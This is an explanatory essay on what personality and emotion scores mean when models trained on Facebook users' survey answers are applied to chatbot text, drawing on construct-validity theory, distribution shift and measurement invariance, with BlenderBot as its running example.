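# Scoring AI-generated text with personality and emotion models built on human surveys

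## How questionnaire answers become a model that scores text

Language-based personality assessment estimates people's psychological characteristics from what they write. Researchers gather text from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, fit a statistical model that predicts the answers from the words, and then apply the model to text by people who never took the questionnaire. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the method on blogs and Facebook posts. More recently, researchers have run the same models on text produced by chatbots, spambots and other automated systems, and have reported the output as the machine's agreeableness or empathy. They have done the same with programs that score emotion, many of which are not based on questionnaires.

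In one conversation with BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, the user complains that things never go smoothly. BlenderBot replies that it hopes they will turn around soon and recommends thinking of all the good things in life. *Psychological Metrics for Dialog System Evaluation* (Giorgi, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) prints this exchange alongside the full conversation's scores, 3.78 for agreeableness and 1.45 for empathy.

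A regression model produced the agreeableness score of 3.78 from the words in the conversation. No person rated the conversation for agreeableness, and BlenderBot answered no questionnaire. Giorgi and colleagues computed the score "across the entire conversation" but don't specify whether that included the user's own lines. They also give no scale, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it is high. Interpreting it requires looking at the Facebook users whose answers were used to build the model.

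### Traits and questionnaires

Agreeableness is a construct, a psychological attribute that researchers can't observe directly and infer from things they can. Psychologists distinguish states from traits. A state is a thought, feeling or behaviour at a particular place and time, such as anger during an argument. A trait holds across situations, stays fairly stable over time and differs between people. Emotions are states and personality consists of traits, which is why Giorgi and colleagues score emotion for single turns but agreeableness only for the whole conversation.

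The Big Five, the dominant description of personality, has five broad traits: openness (imagination, interest in ideas), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (talkativeness, energy), agreeableness and neuroticism (how easily a person gets upset). UBC Sauder's *Five Item Personality Inventory (FIPI)*, a very short test, describes agreeableness as good-naturedness, cooperativeness and trust.

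Researchers usually measure these traits by asking people about themselves. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of statements, and its sample questionnaire has fifty of them, ten per trait. The agreeableness statements include "Have a soft heart" and "Take time out for others", as well as "Insult people", which indicates low agreeableness. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The instructions tell them to describe themselves as they generally are now, compared with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age.

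Under the IPIP rule, "Very Accurate" earns 5 points and "Very Inaccurate" earns 1, with the order reversed for statements like "Insult people". Adding the points for ten statements gives a total between 10 and 50, and a total of 38 is an average of 3.8 per statement. The survey score is the number a person gets this way by answering a questionnaire about themselves.

The empathy score of 1.45 is based on the Empathic Concern scale, part of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index that the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s. The scale covers feelings of sympathy and concern for people in difficulty. It leaves out other kinds of empathy, such as skill at taking another person's point of view, for which the Index has a separate scale. BlenderBot's scores of 1.45 for empathy and 3.78 for agreeableness derive from different questionnaires and different models, so the lower empathy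 score doesn't show that the chatbot was less empathetic than agreeable.

### What a correlation measures

Researchers judge these models mostly by correlation, written *r*, between two measurements of the same people, such as survey score and predicted score. To calculate it, they express each person's two scores as distances from their respective averages, in units of standard deviation (the typical spread around the average). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over everyone. People who are above average on both measurements, or below average on both, raise *r*, and people who are above average on one and below average on the other lower it. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

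*Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media* (Sap, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports a correlation of about *r* = .83 between Facebook users' ages and the ages predicted from their words. For the agreeableness model behind the 3.78, *r* is .35. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation between people that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is roughly 69 percent for age and 12 percent for agreeableness.

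Because *r* is calculated from distances to the average, it doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Adding a full point to every prediction leaves *r* unchanged. Prediction errors can also grow with little change in *r*, as they did with the age model. On a random sample of users, its predictions were off by 3.4 years on average. On a second sample, with age groups of nearly equal size and therefore many more older people, the average error rose to 6.9 years, but *r* fell only from .84 to .80. A good correlation is evidence that a model places people roughly correctly relative to one another, but not that a particular score, such as 3.78, is right for anybody.

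### The Facebook personality model

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, built the model that produced BlenderBot's agreeableness score. Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let users take psychological tests and share the results with friends. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012. Park and colleagues selected users under 65 who had given the application access to their status messages, stated their age and gender, and written at least 1,000 words. That left 71,556 people and over 15 million messages. Half of the people were 20 or younger, and 63 percent were female. Each had answered between 20 and 100 IPIP statements. The researchers set 4,824 people aside for testing and built the model on the other 66,732.

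**Counting words and phrases.** A program splits each person's messages into words, and it treats emoticons, runs of exclamation marks and spellings like "omg" as words too. It also collects phrases of two or three words that turn up far more often than chance would produce, such as "happy birthday". The test for a phrase compares how often it occurs with how often it would occur if its words fell together at random:

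pmi(phrase) = log [ p(phrase) / (p(first word) × p(second word) × …) ]

Park and colleagues kept the 24,530 words and phrases that at least 1 percent of users had written. Each one enters the model as both a relative frequency (the count divided by the person's total words) and a yes or no for whether the person ever used it. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) had already worked this way with 75,000 volunteers in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. They called it an open-vocabulary approach because the vocabulary comes from the data rather than from a list a psychologist drew up beforehand.

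**Finding topics.** An algorithm with the name latent Dirichlet allocation groups words that tend to occur in the same messages. Park and colleagues had it produce 2,000 such groups, or topics. One of them contains *human*, *beings*, *spiritual*, *compassion*, *reality* and *universe*. The algorithm works without any information about who wrote a message or how they answered the questionnaire. A person's loading on a topic is then

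p(topic, person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

with the sum running over all words. Someone who often writes "spiritual" and "reality" loads heavily on the topic above.

Two sets of 24,530 features plus 2,000 topics make 51,060 in total, many of them useless or redundant. For each trait, the researchers removed features with little or no correlation with the survey score. For agreeableness, this left 4,671 frequencies, 6,070 yes-or-no marks and 1,420 topics. Principal components analysis, which replaces overlapping features with a smaller set of weighted combinations, then produced a final set of 5,106.

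**Fitting the weights.** Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between actual and predicted scores as small as possible. With thousands of overlapping features it would also fit accidents of the sample. Ridge regression therefore adds a charge for large weights, and minimises

Σ (survey score − predicted score)² + λ Σ (weight)²

where λ sets how heavy the charge is. The charge pulls all weights towards zero. Each weight becomes a little biased, but the set as a whole varies less from sample to sample and predicts better for new people. Park and colleagues fitted five such regressions, one per trait.

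**Scoring new text.** Once the weights exist, the questionnaire drops out. Sap and colleagues write the general formula for models of this kind as a weighted sum plus a constant:

predicted score = w₀ + Σ w_f × x_f

Here x_f is the value of feature f in the new text, w_f is its weight and w₀ is the constant. The blends in the Facebook model are themselves weighted sums of features, so its score still has this form, with one weight for each surviving word frequency, yes-or-no mark and topic.

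This toy example shows the arithmetic with invented weights for only three words. The constant is 3.60, and the text has 100 words.

| Word | Weight | Share of the text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | +5 | 2 in 100 | +0.10 |
| wonderful | +8 | 1 in 100 | +0.08 |
| damn | −12 | 1 in 100 | −0.12 |

The score is 3.60 + 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.12 = 3.66. Replacing "damn" with a word that has no weight would raise it to 3.78. "Damn" lowers the score by 0.12 whether it is part of an insult or of "damn, I'm so sorry to hear that". The real model also works from counts, but it includes phrases and topics, which capture some context. Either model returns a number for any input. A text with none of the three words scores 3.60 in the toy version, and a page of Hungarian would score at or near the constant in the real one.

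Park and colleagues found that words like "great" and "wonderful" went with high predicted agreeableness, and "damn" and "bullshit" with low. The words linked to extraversion are less obviously about manner. "Party" and "stoked" went with high predictions, and "computer", "book" and "chemistry" with low ones. The model's weights reflect which words accompanied which questionnaire answers among mostly young Facebook users between 2009 and 2011, including words about how they spent their time. A text about chemistry homework will therefore tend to score as introverted, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

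The empathy model was built the same way on a smaller scale. Giorgi and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to data from 2,805 people who had shared their Facebook statuses and answered the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. The model uses the 2,000 topics but no phrase counts, and its correlation with the survey scores is even lower, at .26. With 2,000 features and fewer than 3,000 people, it relies heavily on the penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

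Building these two models took thousands of volunteers, but running one takes seconds, and the parts are easy to share. DLATK, a text-analysis toolkit, offers the age and gender word lists and a set of 2,000 Facebook topics on its *Packaged Datasets* download page. As a result, researchers reuse a personality model built for Facebook users, unchanged, for other purposes. For instance, in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors Expressed by LLMs*, Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) ran both the personality and the empathy regression on essays and reviews by large language models, though they cautioned that models from social media may not carry over to such text.

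### Other scorers and where their labels come from

Papers on machine text often report scores from survey-trained regressions alongside scores from tools built in other ways. *Characterizing Social Spambots by their Human Traits* (Giorgi, Ungar and Schwartz, 2021) describes Twitter accounts using 17 "human traits". Only the five personality scores are based on a psychological questionnaire. Age and gender come from a model trained on data that listed each user's age and gender, and word lists provide the other two sentiment scores and eight emotion scores. Two of the five "psychological metrics" in the BlenderBot paper are survey-trained.

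Scorers differ in where their labels, the answers that count as correct during training, come from, and some have no labels at all. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), for decades the standard tool in psychology, is a lexicon, a set of word lists in over 60 categories such as pronouns, emotion words and social words. It measures what share of a text falls into each category. Its compilers assigned words to categories based on theory, without fitting them to anyone's questionnaire answers. Park and colleagues recount that other researchers later used the category percentages to predict self-reported personality, with the self-reports serving as labels for the prediction models.

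The emotion lexicons from Canada's National Research Council (NRC) do have labels, which come from two sources. For the NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon, crowd workers judged single words. The NRC Hashtag Emotion Lexicon began with tweets whose authors had added a tag such as #anger or #joy. An automatic procedure then weighted each word by its association with the tags, counting a sarcastic #joy as joy. Tweet authors supply the labels themselves, as people answering a questionnaire do, but each label describes one message and is chosen for an audience.

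Giorgi and colleagues used this hashtag lexicon to score emotion in the BlenderBot conversation. They added up the word weights for each of eight emotions and computed the entropy of the totals, which measures how evenly they are spread. Two exchanges had entropies of 2.01 and 1.97. If they used natural logarithms, the highest possible value for eight emotions is about 2.08, so a few lines of encouragement scored as an almost even mix of all eight, including anger and disgust.

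Fine-tuned classifiers are neural networks that learn general patterns from large amounts of text and are then trained further on labelled examples. Unlike a lexicon, they take word order and context into account. The labels can come from any source, including questionnaires. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting* describes a BERT model fine-tuned on the questionnaire answers of 1,105 Reddit users in fiction-writing communities. Like the Facebook regression, it estimates personality as measured by a questionnaire. Emotion classifiers are more often trained on labels from outside annotators, who read a short text and choose the emotion they find in it. These labels record the reader's impression, which may differ from what the author felt.

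An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, for example by rating its empathy from 1 to 5. It usually needs no labelled examples. Without them, the meaning of a 4 depends on the prompt's wording and the model's training, so rewording the prompt in effect creates a different scorer.

An "empathy score" may therefore be an estimate of how an author would fill in Davis's questionnaire, a prediction of how annotators would judge the text, or a language model's answer to a prompt. These scores could agree in practice, but that has to be tested, since sharing a name is not evidence that they do.

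### Trait, survey score and predicted score

Even if a person had written BlenderBot's lines, 3.78 would be an indirect measure of that person's agreeableness, because the model predicts a questionnaire score from text and the questionnaire score is itself an estimate of the trait. For example, a man whose colleagues find him hard to work with might see himself as kind and mark "Have a soft heart" as very accurate. On Facebook, he might post birthday wishes and football results. His agreeableness would be low and his survey score high, while his predicted score would depend on the language in his posts.

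A survey score can differ from the trait it measures because people may not know themselves well, their answers may reflect how they want to appear, and a handful of statements per trait gives a rougher measurement than twenty. Park and colleagues suggest that for agreeableness in particular, reports from people who know the person might be a more accurate basis for a model than self-reports, but they used self-reports for practical reasons. The predicted score can differ from the survey score because people's words don't reveal everything about their answers, and the regression can miss some of what the words do reveal.

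The regression was fitted only to survey scores. If many people in the training sample resembled this man, the model's weights would reflect their flattering views of themselves. More data and a better algorithm can bring predicted scores closer to survey scores, but they can't correct a survey score that describes the person inaccurately.

The BlenderBot conversation has a predicted score but no survey score. The formula would have produced the same 3.78 if a person had typed the same words, so the score cannot show whether BlenderBot has the trait being scored.

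## Theory: what a score can mean when no person wrote the text

Psychologists had to connect test scores with attributes they couldn't observe long before anyone scored a chatbot. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests gave little trouble, such as a block puzzle used in hiring. An employer can compare puzzle scores with later job performance without knowing which ability the puzzle measures. A test of anxiety lacks such a criterion (an independent measure against which researchers check a score), because no single observation counts as a person's true level of anxiety. The committee introduced the term construct validity for this problem. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out what evidence could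 address it.

Their main example is a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. In the example, scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety is the better interpretation, because a test of ambition should have correlated more strongly with social class and vocational aims.

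Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the web of relations around it, which they called its nomological network. Very different procedures can therefore measure the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two differently, because one theory covers both. In chatbot scoring, by contrast, the procedure is identical for Facebook users and for BlenderBot, including the model weights, but the theory that links agreeableness to behaviour is about people. Cronbach and Meehl's definition of a construct begins "some postulated attribute of people".

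### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The Facebook agreeableness model's correlation of .35 supports inferring a Facebook user's approximate position on a questionnaire from that user's posts. Someone can apply the same weights and arithmetic to a chatbot's text, but a conclusion about the chatbot is a different inference that needs its own evidence.

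Some psychometricians reject the idea that validity depends on interpretation. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the measurement outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury. On this view, validity is a property of the instrument and doesn't depend on what anyone knows or how they intend to use the result.

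Even under the causal definition, software that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another. Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *Valid for What?* that causes operate only under some background conditions. A mercury thermometer stops responding to temperature once the mercury has frozen. An intelligence test that is valid for people who can read can be useless for people who can't. Researchers who have validated a self-esteem scale in France still ask whether it is valid in Chile, even after a good translation. The causal definition therefore has to specify a population and circumstances, and Larroulet Philippi argues that it must also specify the purpose of the measurement.

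The causal definition is useful for machine text because it is demanding. It requires that a chatbot have some level of agreeableness, and that a more agreeable chatbot would produce different words because it is more agreeable. Showing that the scores look plausible, or that they differ between chatbots, establishes neither condition.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought these ideas to computer science, where researchers mostly judge a model by how well it predicts cases it wasn't trained on. The paper lists seven aspects of construct validity, each of which is a matter of degree. The scores should look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with established measures of it, and not correlate with unrelated constructs more than they should. They should also predict relevant things not used to build the measure, support known hypotheses about the construct, and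 have acceptable consequences when people use them.

A case from American healthcare shows why accurate prediction isn't enough. Hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models used future costs as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for medical need. But costs depend on access to care as well as health, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Jacobs and Wallach, citing research by Obermeyer and colleagues, report that only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. More accurate cost predictions wouldn't have helped, because the error was treating cost as need.

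Even for Facebook users, the .35 for agreeableness is likewise evidence only that the predictions track questionnaire answers, not that they track how people treat others.

### Facebook likes and the trouble with "direct" measurement

Giorgi and colleagues, who computed BlenderBot's scores, distinguish their measures from proxies. They describe their measures as "grounded against validated psychological instruments" and contrast them with personas (the character descriptions that developers give to chatbots) and Facebook likes. Likes correlate with personality, they write, but are "not direct assessments of the constructs".

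The same objection applies to the scores in their paper. Words and likes are both traces of behaviour that happen to correlate with certain questionnaire answers. A regression from likes to the same questionnaire would be grounded in a validated instrument in exactly the same sense as the word-based model, because the instrument in both cases is the questionnaire.

A better defence of words is that some of them are closer to the trait. Psychologists distinguish between tests that sample a behaviour and tests that pick up signs of it. People answering the IPIP questionnaire report whether they insult others, and an insult in a Facebook post is a sample of that behaviour, whereas liking a page about gardening could at most be a sign. But the word-based models make no distinction between the two, and count an insult in the same way as a mention of chemistry homework.

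Signs can predict a trait without being effects of it. Suppose agreeableness rises with age and older people post more about their gardens. Gardening words would then predict agreeableness even if being agreeable didn't lead anyone to garden. Larroulet Philippi notes that the causal definition of validity excludes such indirect instruments, while several philosophers accept them as potentially valid. This dispute may matter little when scoring people, provided the correlation holds, but it matters a great deal when scoring chatbots. A chatbot doesn't age, so it lacks what produced the correlation among people.

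Proxies can still be useful. Questionnaires are indirect measures too, and people can come to trust a proxy more than the criterion they first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it agreed roughly with how hot things felt. They later trusted it over their own skin because its readings fitted better with melting points, gas pressure and eventually a theory of heat. A language-based score could likewise come to be trusted over questionnaires by predicting conduct better. The likes argument is therefore a reason to ask what else both likes and predicted scores predict, and for whom, rather than a reason to prefer predicted scores.

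### Four readings of a score

Someone who reports that a chatbot scored high on agreeableness might mean that the underlying language model is agreeable, that the character it is playing is agreeable, that readers would find the text agreeable, or only that the text contains the kind of language agreeable Facebook users produce. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a bad-tempered novelist can write a gentle priest whom readers find insufferable, in words that a regression scores as average.

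The most ambitious reading is that a score measures a trait of the model, and researchers easily slip into it. Giorgi and colleagues conclude from their metrics that ChatGPT "lacks empathy and personality", although they also warn against thinking of such systems as human or human-like. To support a claim about a trait, a score has to stay roughly the same across topics, users and occasions, differ between models by more than it varies within one, and predict behaviour outside the texts that produced it. A single conversation can't establish any of this. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Such a large change suggests a poor measure rather than a real change in the teacher.

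*LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assesses large language models against six criteria that psychologists use to define personality traits, and concludes that the models fully meet none of them. Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires given to the models rather than from scores computed on text, but the criteria apply to both.

Traits are internal factors rooted in a person's dispositions, and they are stable over time and consistent across situations. On the first property, some studies find coherent patterns in models' answers, while others find that the answers vary with the test format. Evidence on whether models are stable over time is thin and contradictory. Language models do worst on consistency across situations, since rewording a prompt, assigning the model a personality or changing the conversation partner can shift the results substantially.

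Fourth, traits distinguish individuals, but language models tend towards the same flattering profile, high in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Fifth, traits influence behaviour, and studies disagree on whether this holds for language models. Finally, trait terms should be apt summaries of what an individual does. Zierahn and colleagues find it implausible that statements such as "I leave my belongings around" describe a language model. A text scorer doesn't use such statements, but it has a similar problem because its weights for words like "party" reflect the social lives of Facebook users.

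This is a strong case against assuming that human traits carry over, but a weaker one against traits in language models altogether, because several of the six verdicts rest on mixed or missing evidence. "Fully met" is also a strict standard, since people's behaviour varies with the situation too. Much also depends on whether the individual is the model or a chatbot built on it. A language model that plays a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next looks inconsistent, but a customer-service chatbot running on that model with the same instructions every day might be more consistent than most people.

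The case that these scores can mean something starts from a modest idea of a trait. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs that are little more than summaries of behaviours that occur together. Such a construct needs no hidden mechanism, but it does predict behaviour in cases not yet observed, and those predictions can fail. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, similarly defines a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", a systematic pattern in its responses, without claiming that feelings or experience lie behind it. Some of the reviewed studies find stable responses in the more advanced models, and others predict a model's safety scores from its measured values. Zierahn and colleagues themselves think that language models may have stable characteristics of their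 own, and suggest that one could be how strictly a model follows instructions.

Even if such patterns deserve to be called traits, agreeableness may not be one of them. In people, having a soft heart, taking time for others and refraining from insults tend to go together, which justifies giving them one name and one score. In a language model they may not. A chatbot could be unfailingly courteous and still drop a user's request as soon as it became tedious. Ye and colleagues report several studies in which the structure of models' answers didn't match the human one. They compare giving human tests to language models with what cross-cultural psychologists call an imposed etic, the use of a test from one culture in another without checking that the concept means the same there. The best-supported version of the trait reading would therefore begin with patterns found in machine behaviour and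 name them afterwards, whereas a ready-made model (one reused unchanged for a new purpose) applies a name chosen beforehand.

A score might describe the character a language model is playing. Developers routinely tell models which character to play, and Ye and colleagues describe research that uses such instructions to simulate many participants with one model. Some of the researchers they cite regard a language model as a superposition of perspectives, which the context narrows down. On that view, asking how agreeable the model is resembles asking how agreeable an actor's roles are.

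Researchers can test this reading by varying the character and the model separately. If it is right, scores should change with the character and stay similar when only the model changes. A large shift under new instructions is evidence for this reading and against the trait reading. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that if people's scores change greatly when they hear "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth", the scores are weak evidence of their typical behaviour.

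However, the model and the character may not be cleanly separate. Ye and colleagues cite research that found two partly separate mechanisms inside language models, one for values learned in training and another for values that a prompt elicits. Both can produce similar text, so a text score can't distinguish them. It is also unclear how a fictional character would answer a survey. The Facebook model predicts how an author would describe himself or herself, and even in fiction written by humans, the author is not the character.

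**A reader's impression.** Many developers care most about the impression a text makes on its readers. If users experience a support chatbot as cold, what the underlying model is like hardly matters to them. Evidence about readers' impressions is also the easiest to obtain, because developers can ask enough readers to rate the text and compare the ratings with the scores. In ordinary personality assessment, raters' impressions are only an imperfect guide to the trait. Cronbach and Meehl remark that "compulsive rigidity" isn't supposed to mean a patient's "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". With a chatbot, however, the impression it makes on users may be exactly what a developer wants to measure.

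Readers' impressions need careful definition, because what a text expresses can differ from whether it suits the reader. Ye and colleagues describe a study of values in which annotators judged that one response, about wealthy people who may be motivated by the greater good, expressed the value of power. Yet readers who cared about conformity, not power, felt that the response matched their own outlook. Readers may also judge the same words differently when they know that a machine produced them. A survey-trained model's labels come from authors, so its training doesn't guarantee that its scores will agree with readers' impressions. Giorgi and colleagues concede that there's no reason to expect their metrics to correlate with human judgements.

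The least ambitious reading treats a score as **a description of style**, a weighted sum of the text's features. It makes no claim about a mind, a role or an audience, so it needs hardly any evidence beyond a correct calculation. The phrase "psychological factors expressed by LLMs" in the title of Varadarajan and colleagues' paper fits this reading, but it also fits the reading about impressions.

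The score describes style poorly. The formula has thousands of features, so two texts can get the same score without sharing a noticeable characteristic, one because it uses words like "wonderful" and the other because it contains no swearing. A count of swear words or thank-yous would be more informative. The word "agreeableness" makes the score interesting to readers, but treating the score as a measure of style doesn't justify that word. It justifies at most a phrase such as "similarity to the language of Facebook users who described themselves as agreeable", and only if the text resembles something Facebook users wrote.

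### What the regression estimates

Write X for the features of a text and Y for its author's survey score. Ridge regression looks for predictions with small squared errors, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average. If many people in the population had texts with the same features x, the best single guess for all of them would be their mean survey score. The fitted formula f approximates this:

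f(x) ≈ E[ Y | X = x ], among people like those in the training sample

where E stands for the average and the vertical bar for "given". BlenderBot's 3.78 therefore amounts to a statement about people: Facebook users whose messages had these features would average about 3.78 on the questionnaire.

Individuals vary widely around such an average. With a correlation of .35, the spread of survey scores among people with the same prediction is √(1 − .35²), or about 94 percent, of the spread in the whole sample. The predictions themselves spread only about .35 times as widely as the survey scores, because a model with weak evidence is most accurate when it predicts scores near the mean. If chatbots all score near the human average, this may be part of the reason.

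Even the statement about people is uncertain when the text is a conversation. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned from users' whole posting histories and may not work well on short replies or on conversations in general. One reason may be that the model uses yes-or-no features for words and phrases. In a 200-word chat most of these are "no", a combination that hardly anyone in the training sample would have had, since each person had written at least 1,000 words. The same problem would arise if someone scored only a few messages from a talkative Facebook user.

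### Covariate shift, concept shift and the missing label

Statisticians use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to. Write p_train for probabilities in the training population and p_new for those in the new one. In covariate shift, the texts differ but the relation between text and survey score is the same:

p_new(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_new(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

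In concept shift, the relation itself differs:

p_new(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x)

A model trained mainly on students might be applied to retired people, who write less about exams and more about grandchildren. This is covariate shift if retired people and students who write the same text have the same average survey score. Concept shift can occur when a group of friends uses "damn" as a term of affection. Someone who often writes it may be as agreeable as anyone else, but the model lowers their agreeableness score for every use. This can happen even if the group uses each word exactly as often as the training sample did.

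A standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data. Each person x in the training set counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

so that someone whose text is three times as common in the new population counts three times. The method works because of a simple identity. Let L(x, y) be the squared error for a text x with survey score y. The average error in the new population is

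Σ p_new(x) p_new(y | x) L(x, y) = Σ p_train(x) p_train(y | x) w(x) L(x, y)

with both sums running over all texts and scores. The right-hand side contains only training data and weights, so researchers can minimise it without a single survey answer from the new population.

Moving from left to right requires two assumptions. The first is that p_new(y | x) equals p_train(y | x), which is the defining assumption of covariate shift. If "damn" means something else in the new group, giving more weight to training users who wrote "damn" makes the model fit the wrong relation more closely. The second is overlap: p_train(x) must be above zero wherever p_new(x) is, or the weight requires division by zero. The Facebook sample had no users aged 65 or over, so it has no examples to reweight for text that only people of that age write. Machine text also contains much that Facebook users never posted,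 such as a ten-paragraph answer that has headings and opens by praising the reader's question.

Weighting is also unreliable when few training users write like the chatbot. If only 10 of 1,000 users do, and all the chatbot's text resembles theirs, those 10 get weights of 100 and everyone else gets 0, so the model depends entirely on 10 people. No weighting scheme can make up for the missing writers, and a formula that extends a straight line beyond the available data gives only a guess.

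With human writers, researchers can in principle detect covariate shift by comparing texts and concept shift by giving questionnaires to the new group. Concept shift can't be checked this way for machine text. BlenderBot has no survey score, so p_new(y | x) is undefined until someone decides what Y should stand for. The machine could produce answers to a questionnaire, but calling them its survey score assumes that they measure the same thing in a machine as in a person, which is itself in dispute.

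Each of the four readings suggests a different substitute.

| Reading | Possible substitute for the survey score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trait of the model | Conduct in many new situations, or the model's own questionnaire answers | Whether the pattern deserves the name of a human trait |
| Trait of the character | The trait level that the instructions ask for | Whether the model carried out the instructions |
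| Reader's impression | Average rating by readers | What the system does when nobody is rating it |
| Style | None needed | Everything beyond the words |

A researcher who picks a substitute can test whether f(x) predicts it. A good result would support that interpretation of the score but would not be evidence for or against the others. For example, if the scores closely matched the instructions, it would show that the scorer detects the characters the instructions ask for. But a model that can be made to play any character might still have no trait of its own.

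A second scoring model is an inexpensive but risky substitute. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Two models for predicting reoffending may agree closely because both use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Two personality models trained on Facebook posts could likewise agree about a chatbot because both rely on the same mistaken assumption about it.

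### Comparing machines with people

A researcher who reports that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person relies on one more condition, measurement invariance. Equal levels of the construct must lead to equal scores, apart from random error, in both groups:

p(score | level, person) = p(score | level, machine)

Self-reported height on dating websites violates it. According to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A man will therefore tend to report a greater height than a woman who is equally tall, and the average height difference between men and women will look larger than it is.

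For scores that rise in a straight line with the construct, the condition takes a simple form. In group g,

score = a_g + b_g × level + random error

Here a_g is a constant and b_g measures how strongly the score responds to the construct. Invariance requires a and b to be the same for people and machines. If b is the same but a chatbot's training adds half a point to a, a person and a chatbot with the same level of the construct will have scores that differ by half a point. Comparisons among chatbots could still be sound if they all share the same a, but chatbots from different companies may not, since their training and instructions differ.

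Invariance differs from the absence of concept shift because invariance concerns how levels turn into scores, while concept shift concerns what survey score to expect given a text. Suppose the average survey scores of two human groups differ by one point. If the relation p(y | x) is the same in both groups and the model estimates it well, their average predicted scores will also differ by one point. If instead people at the same survey level write alike in both groups, the average predicted scores will differ by only about .35 × .35, or 0.12 of a point, because the predictions are so compressed. A gap of 0.12 in predicted scores could therefore reflect a real difference in survey scores of 0.12 or of a whole point, depending on which assumption holds.

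For machines, the problem arises before invariance can be tested, because the test requires an independent measure of the level, on a scale that means the same for both groups. This is feasible under the impression reading, because readers can rate human and machine texts side by side, and researchers can check whether texts with equal ratings get equal scores. Under the trait reading, researchers would need a measure of agreeableness that works for both people and chatbots. In the research that Zierahn and colleagues cite, even questionnaires do not meet this requirement, because people and language models answer them in structurally different ways. Without such a measure, it is premature to interpret an average score of 3.9 for a chatbot and 3.6 for people as a difference in agreeableness.

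### An example with stock phrases

Cronbach and Meehl considered mathematical analysis of a scoring procedure to be evidence in its own right. One of their examples was a 1950s method of measuring empathy, in which a judge predicted how a briefly observed person would answer a questionnaire. Analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affected how he saw everyone, so they couldn't be read as skill at understanding particular people. A small invented model allows a similar analysis of machine text.

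Suppose that the only feature is the number of polite stock phrases per 100 words, such as "thank you so much" or "happy to help". People choose for themselves how often to use them, and agreeable people use them more. In the training sample, people who use none average 3.4 on the agreeableness questionnaire, people who use one average 3.6 and people who use two average 3.8. The regression finds

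predicted score = 3.4 + 0.2 × phrases per 100 words

and the average person, with one phrase, scores 3.6.

A company now runs two chatbots, one patient and one brusque. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, sets only the number of stock phrases. To replace the survey score, readers rate how considerately each chatbot treats the user, from 1 to 5, after reading its replies with the stock phrases blanked out. The patient chatbot gets 4.5 and the brusque one 2.0.

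| Chatbot | Phrases per 100 words, set by the prompt | Predicted score | Rated conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Patient | 0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Brusque | 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Brusque | 0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The predicted score depends only on the prompt, while the rated conduct depends only on the chatbot. The brusque chatbot therefore scores above the average person with two phrases, and the patient one scores below with none. The regression is correct for people, and a larger training sample would give the same formula.

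Among people, using two more phrases goes with a questionnaire score 0.4 higher, but among these chatbots the average rated conduct is 3.25 with either two phrases or none. In terms of invariance, b is zero for the chatbots and the company sets a. Reweighting the sample of people towards those who use two phrases doesn't correct for this difference, because it gives their average again, 3.8. The problem isn't a lack of overlap, since plenty of people use two phrases or none.

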